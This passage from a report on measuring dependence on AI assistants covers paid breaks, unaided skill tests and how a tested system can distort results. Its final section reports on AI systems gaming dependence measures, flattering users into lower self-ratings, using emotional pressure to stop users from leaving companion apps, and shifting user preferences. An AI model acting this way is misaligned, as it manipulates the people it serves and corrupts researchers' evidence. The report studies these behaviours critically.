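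The price people put on giving up AI has a similar weakness. Economists call the smallest payment someone would accept to go without a product their *willingness to accept*. To get an honest answer, a researcher can ask someone to name that amount and then draw an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as the amount, the person receives the offer and goes without the product. Otherwise, they keep the product and receive no payment. Overstating the amount only risks missing an offer they would have accepted.

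Suppose the programmer earns $400 a day and would get a quarter less done without her assistant. She would lose $1,000 over ten working days, so that might be her price. The man who takes his phone to bed might accept $50, because he has been trying to stop anyway. Judged by price, she would look twenty times as dependent as he does, even though he is the one with a problem. Her price would also fall if version B were simply a worse assistant.

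### Relief, recovery and the wish to return

A break is better evidence of harm if people are better off without the assistant by their own standards. After two weeks, the man might say he is relieved, and the payment he asks for another two weeks might fall from $50 to $10. Since people may only be pleased about being paid, the experimenter should ask again after the payments end. A stronger test is to offer to leave the block in place without payment. Someone who used an assistant for an hour every night and then chooses to keep the block probably didn't want much of that use.

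Not returning is weaker evidence by itself, because people also stop using things they no longer need. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) describes young adults who left their AI partners. Some drifted away once their exams were over or their social lives improved. Others left on purpose because the relationship was taking up too much of their time, which is much closer to a sign of harm. Returning immediately is also ambiguous, since a programmer who uses AI for work would return as soon as the work week began.

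The most useful sign is that people return to neglected activities, because researchers can ask about sleep, friends and hobbies without mentioning AI. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, for example, social contact increased. This suggests that everyday reliance on AI can slightly reduce people's contact with others, but not that participants had lost control of their use. They may never have noticed that they were asking other people for help less often.

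Withdrawal in the addiction sense should cause irritability or craving that peaks soon after people stop using the assistant and fades while it is still gone. The inconvenience of a missing tool should last longer, although it also shrinks as people find workarounds. Daily questions about mood and urges could help distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues found no average effect on emotional state in their experiment, so any withdrawal was probably mild, brief or limited to a few people.

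### Adding a break to the trial of versions A and B

After participants have used version A or B for three months, the experimenter could randomly assign half of each group to go two weeks without any AI assistant and the other half to go one day without one. The table gives invented figures for average hours of sleep at the end of the two weeks.

| | One-day break | Two-week break | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
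| Version A | 6.6 | 7.0 | 0.4 |
| Version B | 6.9 | 7.0 | 0.1 |

Without the break, the trial would show only that people sleep 0.3 hours longer with version B. The break adds a comparison with having no assistant. Here people lose 0.4 hours of sleep with version A and 0.1 with version B, so the restriction removes three quarters of the loss. If they lost 1.4 hours with version A and 1.1 with version B, the restriction would still add 0.3 hours of sleep, but most of the loss would remain.

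Comparing two recoveries takes many participants. The standard error of the loneliness effect in Zhao and colleagues' experiment was about 0.045 with 625 people. With 625 people on each version, the standard error of the difference between two such effects would be

√2 × 0.045 ≈ 0.064,

and the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2.8 × 0.064, or about 0.18 standard deviations. To detect a difference of 0.10, it would need about 4,000 people in total. A smaller trial could still compare how people on each version feel during the break and how much they use the assistant afterwards.

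The experimenter should collect all the main outcomes before telling participants the date of the break, so that the prospect of losing the assistant doesn't affect those outcomes. Participants should still know from the start that a break may come. The block has to cover competing assistants and phones. Everyone should receive the same payment for finishing the surveys, and it should be large enough to give people with the short break a reason to stay. The payment for abstaining should be separate.

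People should not have to accept a fixed payment for taking a break from the AI in order to join the trial. The experimenter can instead record how much each person would need to be paid, and keep surveying those who refuse the break as part of their assigned group. If more people refuse the break in the group assigned to version A, this suggests greater dependence, though they may refuse because A is more useful.

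After the break, participants should get back the version they had before, with no payment for using or avoiding it. The experimenter can then follow their use for at least a month through logs they agreed in advance to share. The experimenter can also ask them again for their price, and whether they want to keep the block, to see if their wish to return has changed.

Some people shouldn't take part in the break. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* warns that stopping may be dangerous in rare cases, such as when a user has a delusional attachment to the system. Everyone else should be able to end the break at any time, as in the Korean diary study. For users of companion chatbots, the experimenter could also use ideas from *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), which proposes ways for platforms to give users closure and direct them towards other people. Excluding some people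 and letting others stop early will remove some of those most affected by version A, so the trial would probably underestimate the worst reactions.

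## Performance without the AI

Researchers can measure how well people work without AI by giving them tasks to do alone and scoring the results. A break from AI shows how people feel and spend their time without it, but it shows little about their performance. Scored tasks also avoid a weakness of questionnaires about over-reliance, which assume that people know what they could do without help.

### Testing, helping and testing again

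In the basic design, researchers test everyone without AI, then randomly assign people to practise with different kinds of assistance or with none. They then take the assistance away and test everyone again, once immediately and once after a delay. The later tests need new tasks because people might remember the answers to the old ones, and because new tasks are hard to game. The delayed test matters because people may do badly on the immediate one out of annoyance at losing the help, or do well because the material is still fresh.

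Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, separates two quantities that such an experiment can estimate. For versions A and B, they would be

effect of earlier use = later unaided score after version B − later unaided score after version A,

effect of having the tool = score with the AI available − score without it.

Trattner stresses that the second quantity doesn't measure dependence or loss of skill. It grows whenever the assistant improves, even if the user's abilities stay the same.

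Karny, Mayer and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with AI Assistance*, found that an AI's suggestions helped people while they had them, but found no effect on performance afterward. In the study, 189 people played a game that involved intercepting moving objects. For the first eight minutes, one group saw an AI's suggestions about where to click, and their scores fell when the suggestions stopped. But over the next eight minutes they did about as well as people who had never had suggestions. With 48 people in each of these groups, a simple comparison would probably not detect an effect smaller than about 0.57 standard deviations. The researchers also suspect that a game of quick, perceptual decisions gives people little thinking to hand over to an AI.

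### How good results can hide a weaker skill

Suppose the programmer from the earlier examples looks for bugs with an assistant. The assistant finds a share *a* of the bugs, and she finds a share *h* of those it misses. Together they find

a + (1 − a) × h.

| | Assistant alone | Programmer alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 60% | 70% | 88% |
| April, after an update to the assistant | 80% | 50% | 90% |

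By April the assistant has improved and the programmer is out of practice. Their joint result is slightly better than in January, although she now finds only half of the bugs on her own. If she had kept her skill, they would find 94%. Losing 20 points of skill therefore costs only 4 points while she has the assistant, but all 20 when it is down. (The calculation assumes that the bugs the assistant misses are no harder for her than the others.)

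In this example she has lost part of a skill. A low unaided score can have other causes, which researchers can partly tell apart.

| Explanation | What researchers would find |
|---|---|
| She lost a skill | She does worse than before on equally hard tasks |
| She never learned it | Her score has not fallen, but people who practised without AI improved more |
| She gives up sooner | She skips more tasks, but does as well as before on those she attempts |
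| She chose not to practise | Her score is low on a skill she had said she didn't need |

Several of these can be true at once. Choosing not to practise isn't harmful in itself. Psychologists call handing mental work to a tool *cognitive offloading*, and people do it whenever they write a shopping list. Offloading becomes a problem if people later need the skill they stopped practising or never meant to give it up.

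### Learning to program with an assistant

Most experiments on unaided performance test whether people learn something new while using AI, so they can't show that anyone lost a skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. Everyone worked for up to 35 minutes, then took a quiz without AI on the library's concepts, reading code and finding errors.

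According to Anthropic, the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. The AI group was not significantly faster. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors, perhaps because people who worked without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them.

Within the AI group, scores varied with what people asked for. Four people who had the assistant write everything averaged 39%, and four who repeatedly had it fix or check their code averaged 24%. Seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%, close to the average for the group without AI. Two who had it write the code and then asked questions about it averaged 86%. These groups are far too small to rank the approaches, and people who ask about concepts might have learned more anyway.

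The pattern fits older research on learning. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) distinguishes *instrumental* help-seeking, asking for just enough help to continue by oneself, from *executive* help-seeking, wanting someone else to do the next step. Executive help gets the task done but tends to go with poorer learning. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, however, delegating was also a sensible response to the instructions, which told everyone to finish as fast as they could. People who have time to learn on the job might use the same assistant differently.

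Shen and Tamkin also had trouble keeping AI out of the comparison group. In their first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about 25% still did, and some used it on the quiz. The researchers then recruited from a different platform and checked screen recordings.

Secret AI use during an unaided test could hide a real difference between versions A and B. Suppose that without AI, people with version A would average 50% and people with version B 57%, but anyone who secretly uses AI gets 95%. If 25% of the first group and 10% of the second cheat, both groups average about 61%. An assistant that people rely on more may also lead to more cheating. In Contractor and Reyes (2026), *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, students who had been allowed to study with AI broke the rules of the test that followed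 more often than the others. Experimenters should therefore supervise the tests.

### Practice effects and the price of help

People get better at most tests just by practising. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave 124 people puzzles that involved ordering six objects according to five logical rules. Everyone took an unaided test, practised for 20 minutes and took another unaided test. During practice, 82 of them could ask a simulated AI for the position of one object at a time. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each request deducted 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in another. People who never asked for help, including those without access to the AI, placed 2.03 objects correctly per minute in the first test and 3.86 in the last.

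| Randomised group | Average requests | Improvement, in correct objects per minute |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 1.95 |
| Expensive help | 3.33 | 1.66 |
| Cheap help | 6.67 | 1.32 |

People with easy access to AI help improved, but by about a third less than people without AI. Without the other groups for comparison, an experimenter might have credited the AI with their progress. The evidence that they improved less is weak, because the difference would not be significant in an ordinary two-sided test. Also, 33 of the 82 people who could ask for help never did, which dilutes any effect of asking.

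All three groups were equally accurate in the final test, but people who had had cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who had worked without AI. Scoring only accuracy would have missed this difference.

The number of requests did not predict how much people improved, once the researchers accounted for initial ability. The share of time that people spent working before they asked for help did predict improvement, but only barely (0.125, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.246). People decided for themselves how long to try, so this doesn't show that waiting causes learning. *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study with similar puzzles, found that heavy users of AI fell behind comparable people, while light users did not. The same caution applies to that result.

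If time spent trying matters, a chatbot's usage log is a poor source of information about learning, because it leaves out whatever the user tried before the first message. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) proposes linking consenting users' logs to tests taken without AI, while randomly varying whether the AI gives answers, hints, feedback or evaluation.

### Giving up when the help disappears

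*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with a total of 1,222 Americans. In each, the researchers randomly assigned people to practise alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar, which would give them the solution if they typed "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone was given three more problems to do alone. People could skip a problem, and there was no penalty for wrong answers, so the researchers interpret skipping as giving up.

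| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group, control group | Skipped: AI group, control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57%, 74% | 20%, 11% |
| 2. Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71%, 77% | 10%, 7% (not significant) |
| 3. Reading comprehension | 168 | 76%, 89% | 8%, 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people in the AI group could use the AI to solve them, so the researchers excluded 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group. In the second experiment, they screened people with an unaided test before practice began, and the effect on solving fell from 0.45 to 0.20 standard deviations.

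Giving up explains only part of the lower scores. In the first experiment, the AI group attempted 80% of the final problems and solved 57%, so they were right on about 71% of those they attempted. The control group was right on 83%. If the AI group had attempted as many problems as the control group (89%) with the same accuracy as before, they would have solved

0.89 × 0.71 ≈ 63%.

That closes about 6 of the 17 points between the groups. This may be an overestimate, since people tend to skip the problems they find hardest. The same calculation gives a similar share, around 40%, for the other two experiments. Most of the gap therefore comes from wrong answers.

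It is less clear why people skipped. Liu and colleagues suggest that a task feels like more effort after people have seen an AI finish it in seconds. But losing a useful tool may also be discouraging for a while. In the second and third experiments, the control group also lost a sidebar, to make the groups more comparable. It contained only solutions they had already seen or general advice on taking tests, so few people can have minded losing it. Pay also didn't depend on the answers, so someone who had just watched GPT-5 do eleven fractions could reasonably have seen no point in doing three more by hand.

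An experimenter can make these explanations less likely by warning people that the help will end, paying them for correct answers, and testing them again on another day. Participants in the logic-puzzle experiment earned money for correct answers in the final test.

In the second experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. People who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. This suggests that hints are harmless, but the people who asked for them may have differed from the others to begin with. The 12% who said they had not used the AI solved 89%, far more than the control group. Both had practised alone, so the gap must reflect differences between the people themselves. The groups had done about equally well on three easy problems at the start, but so short a test can't rule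 out moderate differences in ability.

### Two tutors built on the same model

To measure the effect of restricting an AI, researchers have to compare groups that both have AI. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) did this at a large high school in Turkey in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another used GPT Base, a chat interface much like ChatGPT. A third used GPT Tutor, which included input from teachers and gave students hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

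Practice scores were 48% higher with GPT Base than with textbooks alone, and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. The students then took an exam without AI. Those who had practiced with GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had practiced with textbooks alone, while GPT Tutor users largely avoided this loss. Bastani and colleagues think students used GPT Base as a "crutch".

This trial is the closest existing model for a trial of versions A and B, in which everyone uses AI. Comparing GPT Base with textbooks estimates the effect of introducing AI to a school. Comparing GPT Tutor with GPT Base estimates the effect of changing the AI a school already has, which is the kind of effect a restriction would have. Students also did better during practice with GPT Tutor than with GPT Base, so a less harmful assistant isn't necessarily less useful.

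However, the two tutors differed in their instructions, not in how OpenAI had trained the underlying model. The teachers' input may have made GPT Tutor more accurate as well as less likely to give answers away. An assistant trained without engagement signals might give more hints if users reward complete answers with a thumbs-up, but it wouldn't necessarily. Meta's chat models asked about half as many follow-up questions after training on hearts, so such training can change behavior that matters for teaching. Experimenters should check how often each version gives away answers before they attribute a difference in learning to that behavior.

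In the chess trial described earlier, both groups got automatic tips from an AI, but only one could also ask it for the best move. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* reports that students who got only the tips improved by 64%, while those who could also ask for moves improved by 30%. The gap was still there weeks after training ended. Many of the students who could ask for moves said the extra help made training less enjoyable.

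Limiting access to AI can also backfire, so limits meant to protect learning need to be tested. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave 334 students in Berlin 25 minutes to study an economics text. One group had no AI, another had an AI tutor throughout, and a third got the tutor only after ten minutes of reading. The researchers had predicted that the third group would learn more than the second. But on a test without AI, students who had the tutor throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than the group with no AI, while students who had to wait scored only 0.13 higher, which was not significant. The difference between the two tutor groups was only marginally significant (p = 0.07). Students who had to wait sent many long messages as soon as the tutor appeared, whereas the others gradually worked it into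 their reading.

### Skills that experts already had

To show that AI makes people lose a skill, researchers have to study people who already had it. The best-known evidence is an observational study of colonoscopies by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. Four Polish centres introduced an AI system that helps doctors detect adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, during colonoscopies. The researchers looked only at procedures done without AI by 19 experienced doctors in the three months before and after the change. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before the change and 22.4% of 648 procedures after it, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (interval 1.6 to 10.5).

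The doctors may have become less attentive without the AI. But neither doctors nor patients were assigned at random, and three months is short enough for seasonal differences to matter. If doctors began to use the AI for the patients they were most worried about, the remaining patients would have had fewer adenomas.

A later study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and recorded how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

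| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. For experienced doctors in the Norwegian data, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times as high as before (interval 0.76 to 1.12). In the Polish study, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times as high (0.53 to 0.89). A loss as large as the Polish estimate therefore looks unlikely in the Norwegian data, but a smaller loss is compatible with both studies.

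The Norwegian study wasn't randomised either, and every doctor went through the three periods in the same order. For less experienced doctors, the last period came on average 17 months after the first. They should have improved in that time even without AI, and this improvement could hide a loss of skill. A trial could solve this by introducing the AI at randomly chosen clinics and then measuring detection without AI at every clinic in the trial.

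### How long the effects last

Liu and colleagues tested people straight after a session of 10 to 15 minutes, and Shen and Tamkin's trial finished within 75 minutes. Neither trial can show whether the differences would have lasted until the next day.

Contractor and Reyes gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay, and allowed a randomly chosen group to use AI. They tested the students without AI immediately afterward and again about a week later. The AI group scored 6.7 percentage points higher on the first test than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead, so about 76% of the gain remained. When everyone then wrote a new essay without AI, the AI group's essays were also clearer and more relevant. Within that group, students who had mainly asked for explanations kept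 their higher test scores, while those who had mainly asked the AI to write for them lost the advantage their first essays had shown.

These students learned more with AI, while Shen and Tamkin's programmers learned less. One possible reason is that the students knew their job was to learn and that their test scores would affect their pay, while the programmers' job was to finish quickly. If so, the effect of an assistant depends on what people are trying to do as well as on how it behaves, so a trial of versions A and B should let people pursue their own goals.

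There is less evidence over longer periods, and it is less favourable. Barcaui's *ChatGPT as cognitive crutch* (2025) reports a test given 45 days after students had studied with or without ChatGPT, which was a surprise so that they could not revise for it. Liu and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence of a lasting disadvantage for students who had used AI. Trattner describes a study that tracked 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months, in which homework scores rose and closed-book exam scores fell after students adopted AI. The students chose whether and when to adopt it, so that estimate depends on stronger assumptions than one from a randomised trial.

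How easily a skill comes back also matters. Researchers could let people who score low practise without the AI for an hour, then test them again. If version A users catch up with version B users in that hour, they have lost much less skill than the first score suggests.

### Judging new claims

Trattner proposes a fuller test for one particular skill, judging whether claims are true. Everyone first judges a set of claims without AI. The researchers then randomly assign people to one of four activities:

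- an AI gives its verdict and explanation straight away;
- an AI shows evidence and asks for a judgement before it gives the same verdict and explanation;
- people check claims without AI;
- people do something unrelated for the same length of time.

Between 7 and 14 days later, everyone judges new claims without AI. Some claims resemble the practice claims, some require a different kind of evidence, and some come from another field. This measures *transfer*, or how well people can apply what they learned to new cases.

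Comparing people who practised with AI to people who practised alone shows whether the AI made practice less effective, while comparing them to people who did an unrelated activity shows whether practising with AI helped at all. In an example of Trattner's, people correctly judge 70% of new claims without AI after practising with it, 70% after practising alone and 60% after the unrelated activity. Practice with AI was as good as practice alone and 10 points better than no practice. If having the AI available adds another 20 points, people benefit from using it and do no worse without it than if they had practised alone. An experimenter who knew only about the 20 points might have called them dependent.

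Trattner's study of 552 American adults illustrates the difficulties. After a median of eight days, 474 of them returned to judge 16 new claims. People who had seen the evidence first did slightly worse than people who had seen the verdict first (odds ratio 0.79, interval 0.62 to 1.00), but this result is inconclusive, and one might have expected the opposite. The study also tried to measure the effect of having the AI. Accuracy fell by 19 and 28 percentage points in the two groups when the AI was removed, but everyone had it for the first four claims and lost it for the last four, so tiredness may have contributed. Choosing at random which claims come with AI help would avoid this problem.

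In a study by Rani and colleagues, as MIT Media Lab describes it, people discussed news items with a chatbot in three sessions over four weeks and judged unseen items alone after each discussion. Their accuracy on the unseen items declined over the weeks. The study had no group without AI over the same period, so boredom could have caused the decline.

### Choosing which skills to test

Low unaided scores count as harm only if the skill is worth keeping, and researchers have to decide which skills those are. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz because programmers can easily look up the syntax. They included finding errors because people need that skill to check an AI's work. Liu and colleagues justify testing fractions by arguing that people can't learn algebra without them. This is a good argument for testing children, but it applies less to the adults in their experiments.

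Before randomly assigning participants to version A or B, the experimenter could ask them to list the tasks they do with AI and say which they want to be able to do alone in a year. The programmer might name finding bugs but not writing documentation, and would then take a test of each without the AI. If people did better with version B only on skills they were happy to leave to the AI, the restriction would have achieved little for them. Asking beforehand prevents people from playing down a skill because they have already lost it.

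Matching tests to people in this way also makes differences easier to detect. Three months with a different assistant won't change how well someone does fractions if they only use it to write letters. Unaided tests cover only one kind of harm, the loss of skill. The man who takes his phone to bed may lose none, so his sleep and his attempts to cut down need separate measures.

The difference between two assistants is likely to be smaller than the difference between an assistant and none. If it were 0.10 standard deviations, half the effect in Liu and colleagues' second experiment, the trial would need about 1,570 people on each version. An unaided test at the start would reduce this to about 800 if its scores correlated at 0.7 with those on the final test.

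## How a tested system can distort each measure

In the trial of versions A and B, participants talk to the system under test for three months before researchers measure how dependent they are. During that time, the system can change the results without changing anyone's dependence. Nobody has to intend this. Training makes a model more likely to repeat whatever scored well, and a developer who releases the best-scoring of several versions gets much the same effect. It can happen in four ways:

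- the developer trains the system on the measure, or on something that predicts it;
- the system changes how users describe their own habits;
- use moves to a form or place that researchers don't count;
- the system changes what users want, so that they no longer object to their use.

### Training on the measure

Meta's experiment with heart reactions shows that a developer can train on a signal that users rarely give. Han and colleagues collected 100,000 messages that had received a heart and 900,000 that had not, and trained a small model to tell them apart. They used it to score ten versions of Meta's assistant on a fixed set of prompts. The scores correlated at 0.95 with changes in how often users left hearts. Han and colleagues recommend using such scores, along with other checks, to decide which models to release.

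A company could do the same with a question about dependence. Suppose that after one conversation in a thousand, it asks users whether they stayed longer than they meant to. With enough responses, it could train a model to predict the answers, and then train the assistant to make "no" more likely. The assistant might get to the point faster, which would be a real improvement. But it might also get more "no" answers by telling people at the end that their time was well spent.

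Choosing between finished versions has a similar effect. Candidate versions can differ in their scores because they really reduce dependence by different amounts, because they affect people's answers in other ways, or by chance. If these three sources are unrelated and roughly normally distributed, then on average

real improvement = measured improvement × V(real) / (V(real) + V(answers) + V(chance)),

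where V is the variance (the square of the standard deviation) that each source contributes, and both improvements are relative to the average candidate. If the three variances are equal and the chosen version scores 0.06 points better than average, only 0.02 points of that are real. Testing the chosen version on new people removes the part due to chance but not the part due to changed answers.

Chai Research, which runs a companion app, provides an early example of choosing replies by engagement. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) left the chatbot unchanged but had it write several possible replies to each message. A second model then picked the one predicted to get the best response from the user. The researchers compared three of these selection models with a baseline that used no selection.

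| What the second model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The model that lengthened conversations most was the worst of the three at bringing people back, so a restriction that covered only session length would miss a more effective way to retain users. The table also shows that training can affect a delayed measure. Chai increased 30-day retention by almost a third using signals available within minutes, although Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals such as retention can be hard to predict from a model's replies.

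These two experiments come close to the trial of versions A and B. Meta compared models trained with and without an engagement signal, and Chai compared the same chatbot with and without selection by such signals. Their published results cover reactions, conversation length and retention, but not dependence. A questionnaire could have detected a difference of about 0.014 points, assuming 10,000 users per group, as in Chai's retention tests, and the standard deviation from the MIT and OpenAI trial. However, many more users would have remained in one group than in the other to answer it, so Chai would also have had to survey people who had left.

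Chai found that one extra second of delay shortened conversations by 3%. Two versions being compared should therefore respond equally fast, or the slower one may seem less habit-forming.

*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a video recommender trained by reinforcement learning on feedback from live users. This increased time in the app by 0.30%, compared with 0.27% for training on a reward model, which learns to predict feedback. The report argues that real feedback reduces *reward hacking*, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. Real feedback does avoid the reward model's prediction errors, but it doesn't help when the feedback is a poor guide to what is good for people, as with the thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI used for its withdrawn GPT-4o update.

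### Changing what users say about themselves

Suppose the company has several candidates for version B and keeps the one whose users score lowest on a questionnaire about problematic use. That candidate happens to reassure users who worry about overuse. When the man who takes his phone to bed types at one in the morning that he ought to stop, it tells him that many people unwind this way and that his use sounds healthy.

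The table gives invented results for 1,000 users of each version, 100 of whom have a problem like his. The figures for attempts to cut down come from records of limits that people set for themselves and then overrode, not from the questionnaire.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of the 100, from 1 to 5 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Average score of the other 900 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Average score of all 1,000 | 1.29 | 1.21 |
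| Number of the 100 who tried to cut down | 60 | 60 |
| Number who tried and failed | 45 | 45 |
| Average sleep of the 100, in hours | 6.2 | 6.2 |

The average score falls by 0.08 points, which is more than a quarter of its distance from the minimum. A researcher with only the questionnaire would report that the restriction had worked well. But as many people as before fail to cut down, and they sleep no longer.

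Reassurance could also lower the number of failed attempts. If it convinced 20 of the 60 people not to try, and three quarters of the other 40 failed, the number of failures would drop from 45 to 30. This is another reason to count attempts as well as failures, and to check whether sleep or work improved.

Reassurance is sometimes warranted. The programmer may worry about spending eight hours a day with an assistant, even though it does her no harm. If version B correctly tells her so and she stops worrying, she is better off. A questionnaire can't distinguish her from the man, because both now give lower ratings.

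There is good evidence that an AI system can change how people judge their own behaviour. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with an AI for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the AI either to support what the person had done or to disapprove of it. The table gives the effects of supportive replies compared with disapproving ones.

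| Rating after one conversation | Effect of supportive replies |
|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −10% |
| Quality of the replies | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's abilities | +8% |
| Trust in its integrity | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +13% |

In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined being in someone else's conflict and read a single reply. The effects on their judgement were larger. Telling people that the reply came from an AI did not protect them, even though they trusted it less than a reply they thought a person had written.

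People also didn't seem to recognise flattery. In a preprint of the same research, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that people described the supportive AI as objective, fair or unbiased about as often as they did the disapproving one. Asking users whether an assistant is honest with them is therefore a poor way to check whether it has influenced their answers.

Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version for comparison, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from people reacting against criticism. The researchers also asked about quarrels rather than AI use, so applying the result to dependence questionnaires is an extrapolation. Despite the paper's title, trust and willingness to return aren't the same as dependence, since people would also trust a good doctor and be willing to return to one.

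Still, one conversation shifted people's views of their own conduct by about a point on a seven-point scale. The worked example requires a shift of 0.8 points on a five-point scale, among a tenth of users, after three months of conversations. That seems possible, particularly because people's reports of their AI use can already differ from their logs, as may have happened after the two-week break from ChatGPT.

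### Moving use out of sight

Suppose people talk to version A twice a day for 30 minutes each time, and to version B six times a day for ten minutes each time. They spend an hour a day with either version, but the average session is two thirds shorter with B. If the researchers chose session length as their outcome, B would look like a large improvement. This could happen without any plan to hide use. The models that Meta trained on hearts tended to end conversations, and a user who hadn't finished might have opened a new one.

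People can also shift their use to a competitor's chatbot or to another product from the same company, and the logs of the assistant under test won't record that use.

Only some measures detect how an AI system replies when a user says goodbye. In an audit reported in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), GPT-4o played a user who chatted briefly with a companion app and then said goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies from each of six apps. In five of the apps, an average of 37% of replies used emotional pressure to keep the user there, for example by complaining that the user was leaving too soon or hinting at something they would miss. None of the replies from the sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, did this.

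The audit can't show why the apps respond this way. Developers may have instructed the models to do so or trained them on engagement, but a model that imitates romantic fiction might produce clingy goodbyes without either.

The researchers then tested the effect on 1,161 people, who talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and could stay for up to 10 more minutes. After a neutral reply, people stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.2 messages on average. When the chatbot replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Ratings of curiosity helped explain why people stayed longer, but ratings of enjoyment did not. A second experiment with 1,160 people found the same pattern, whether the earlier conversation lasted 5 or 15 minutes.

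So an assistant can keep people longer without their enjoying it more. Satisfaction ratings would not detect this, and neither would some questions about wanting to leave. In a further study, 1,137 people each read one of the replies. Those who read the "one more thing" reply were no more inclined to stop using the app than those who read a neutral one, but they rated the reply as more manipulative when asked directly about manipulation. Cruder replies, such as one in which the chatbot grabs the user's arm, made people much more likely to want to quit.

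Logs would show the extra messages people send after an emotionally manipulative reply, but researchers could mistake those messages for interest. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations in which people had continued after such a reply. In about three quarters of them, people repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were being polite to the chatbot.

An experimenter could count the minutes that people stay after saying goodbye, but people said goodbye in only 12–23% of conversations in three sets of chat records. The measure is also easy to game. An assistant trained to reduce this time might learn to raise tempting new topics one message earlier, when the user is about to leave but hasn't said so. The measured time would then fall even though people stayed in the conversation just as long.

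### Changing what users want

The economic test of self-control compares how much people use an assistant with how much they planned to use it. In January, a man plans to spend 30 minutes a night with a chatbot and spends 50. By June he has lost interest in his friends, plans to spend 90 minutes and spends 90. The gap has fallen from 20 minutes to zero, so the test would indicate that he no longer has a self-control problem.

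Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They represented a user's preferences as a list of numbers *u* and an item of content as a list *x*. The item's value to the user is u · x, calculated by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. A system can increase this value by finding better items or by changing *u* to make its existing items more appealing. In their simulations, recommenders trained for long-term engagement pushed users' preferences towards one point. Recommenders that considered only the user's next choice also did this, but to a lesser extent.

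Measures of engagement can't detect such a change, because they use whatever preferences the person has now. Carroll and colleagues propose comparing them with the preferences the person would have developed without the system's influence:

shift = value of the chosen items under current preferences − value under "natural" preferences.

Suppose someone who rarely watches the news values a news video at 0.2. After months of recommendations, she values it at 0.9. Without them, her valuation would have risen only to 0.3, so the recommendations shifted it by 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. Carroll and colleagues would treat a large shift as a reason to look more closely, not as proof of harm, because people also acquire tastes they are glad to have.

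One study based its estimate of natural preferences on simulated users who saw random content. Researchers who study real people can use a randomised comparison instead. If users of version A plan to spend 90 minutes a day after three months and users of version B plan to spend 40, the versions have affected what people want. But if both versions increase planned use equally, researchers would need a third group without an assistant to detect the increase.

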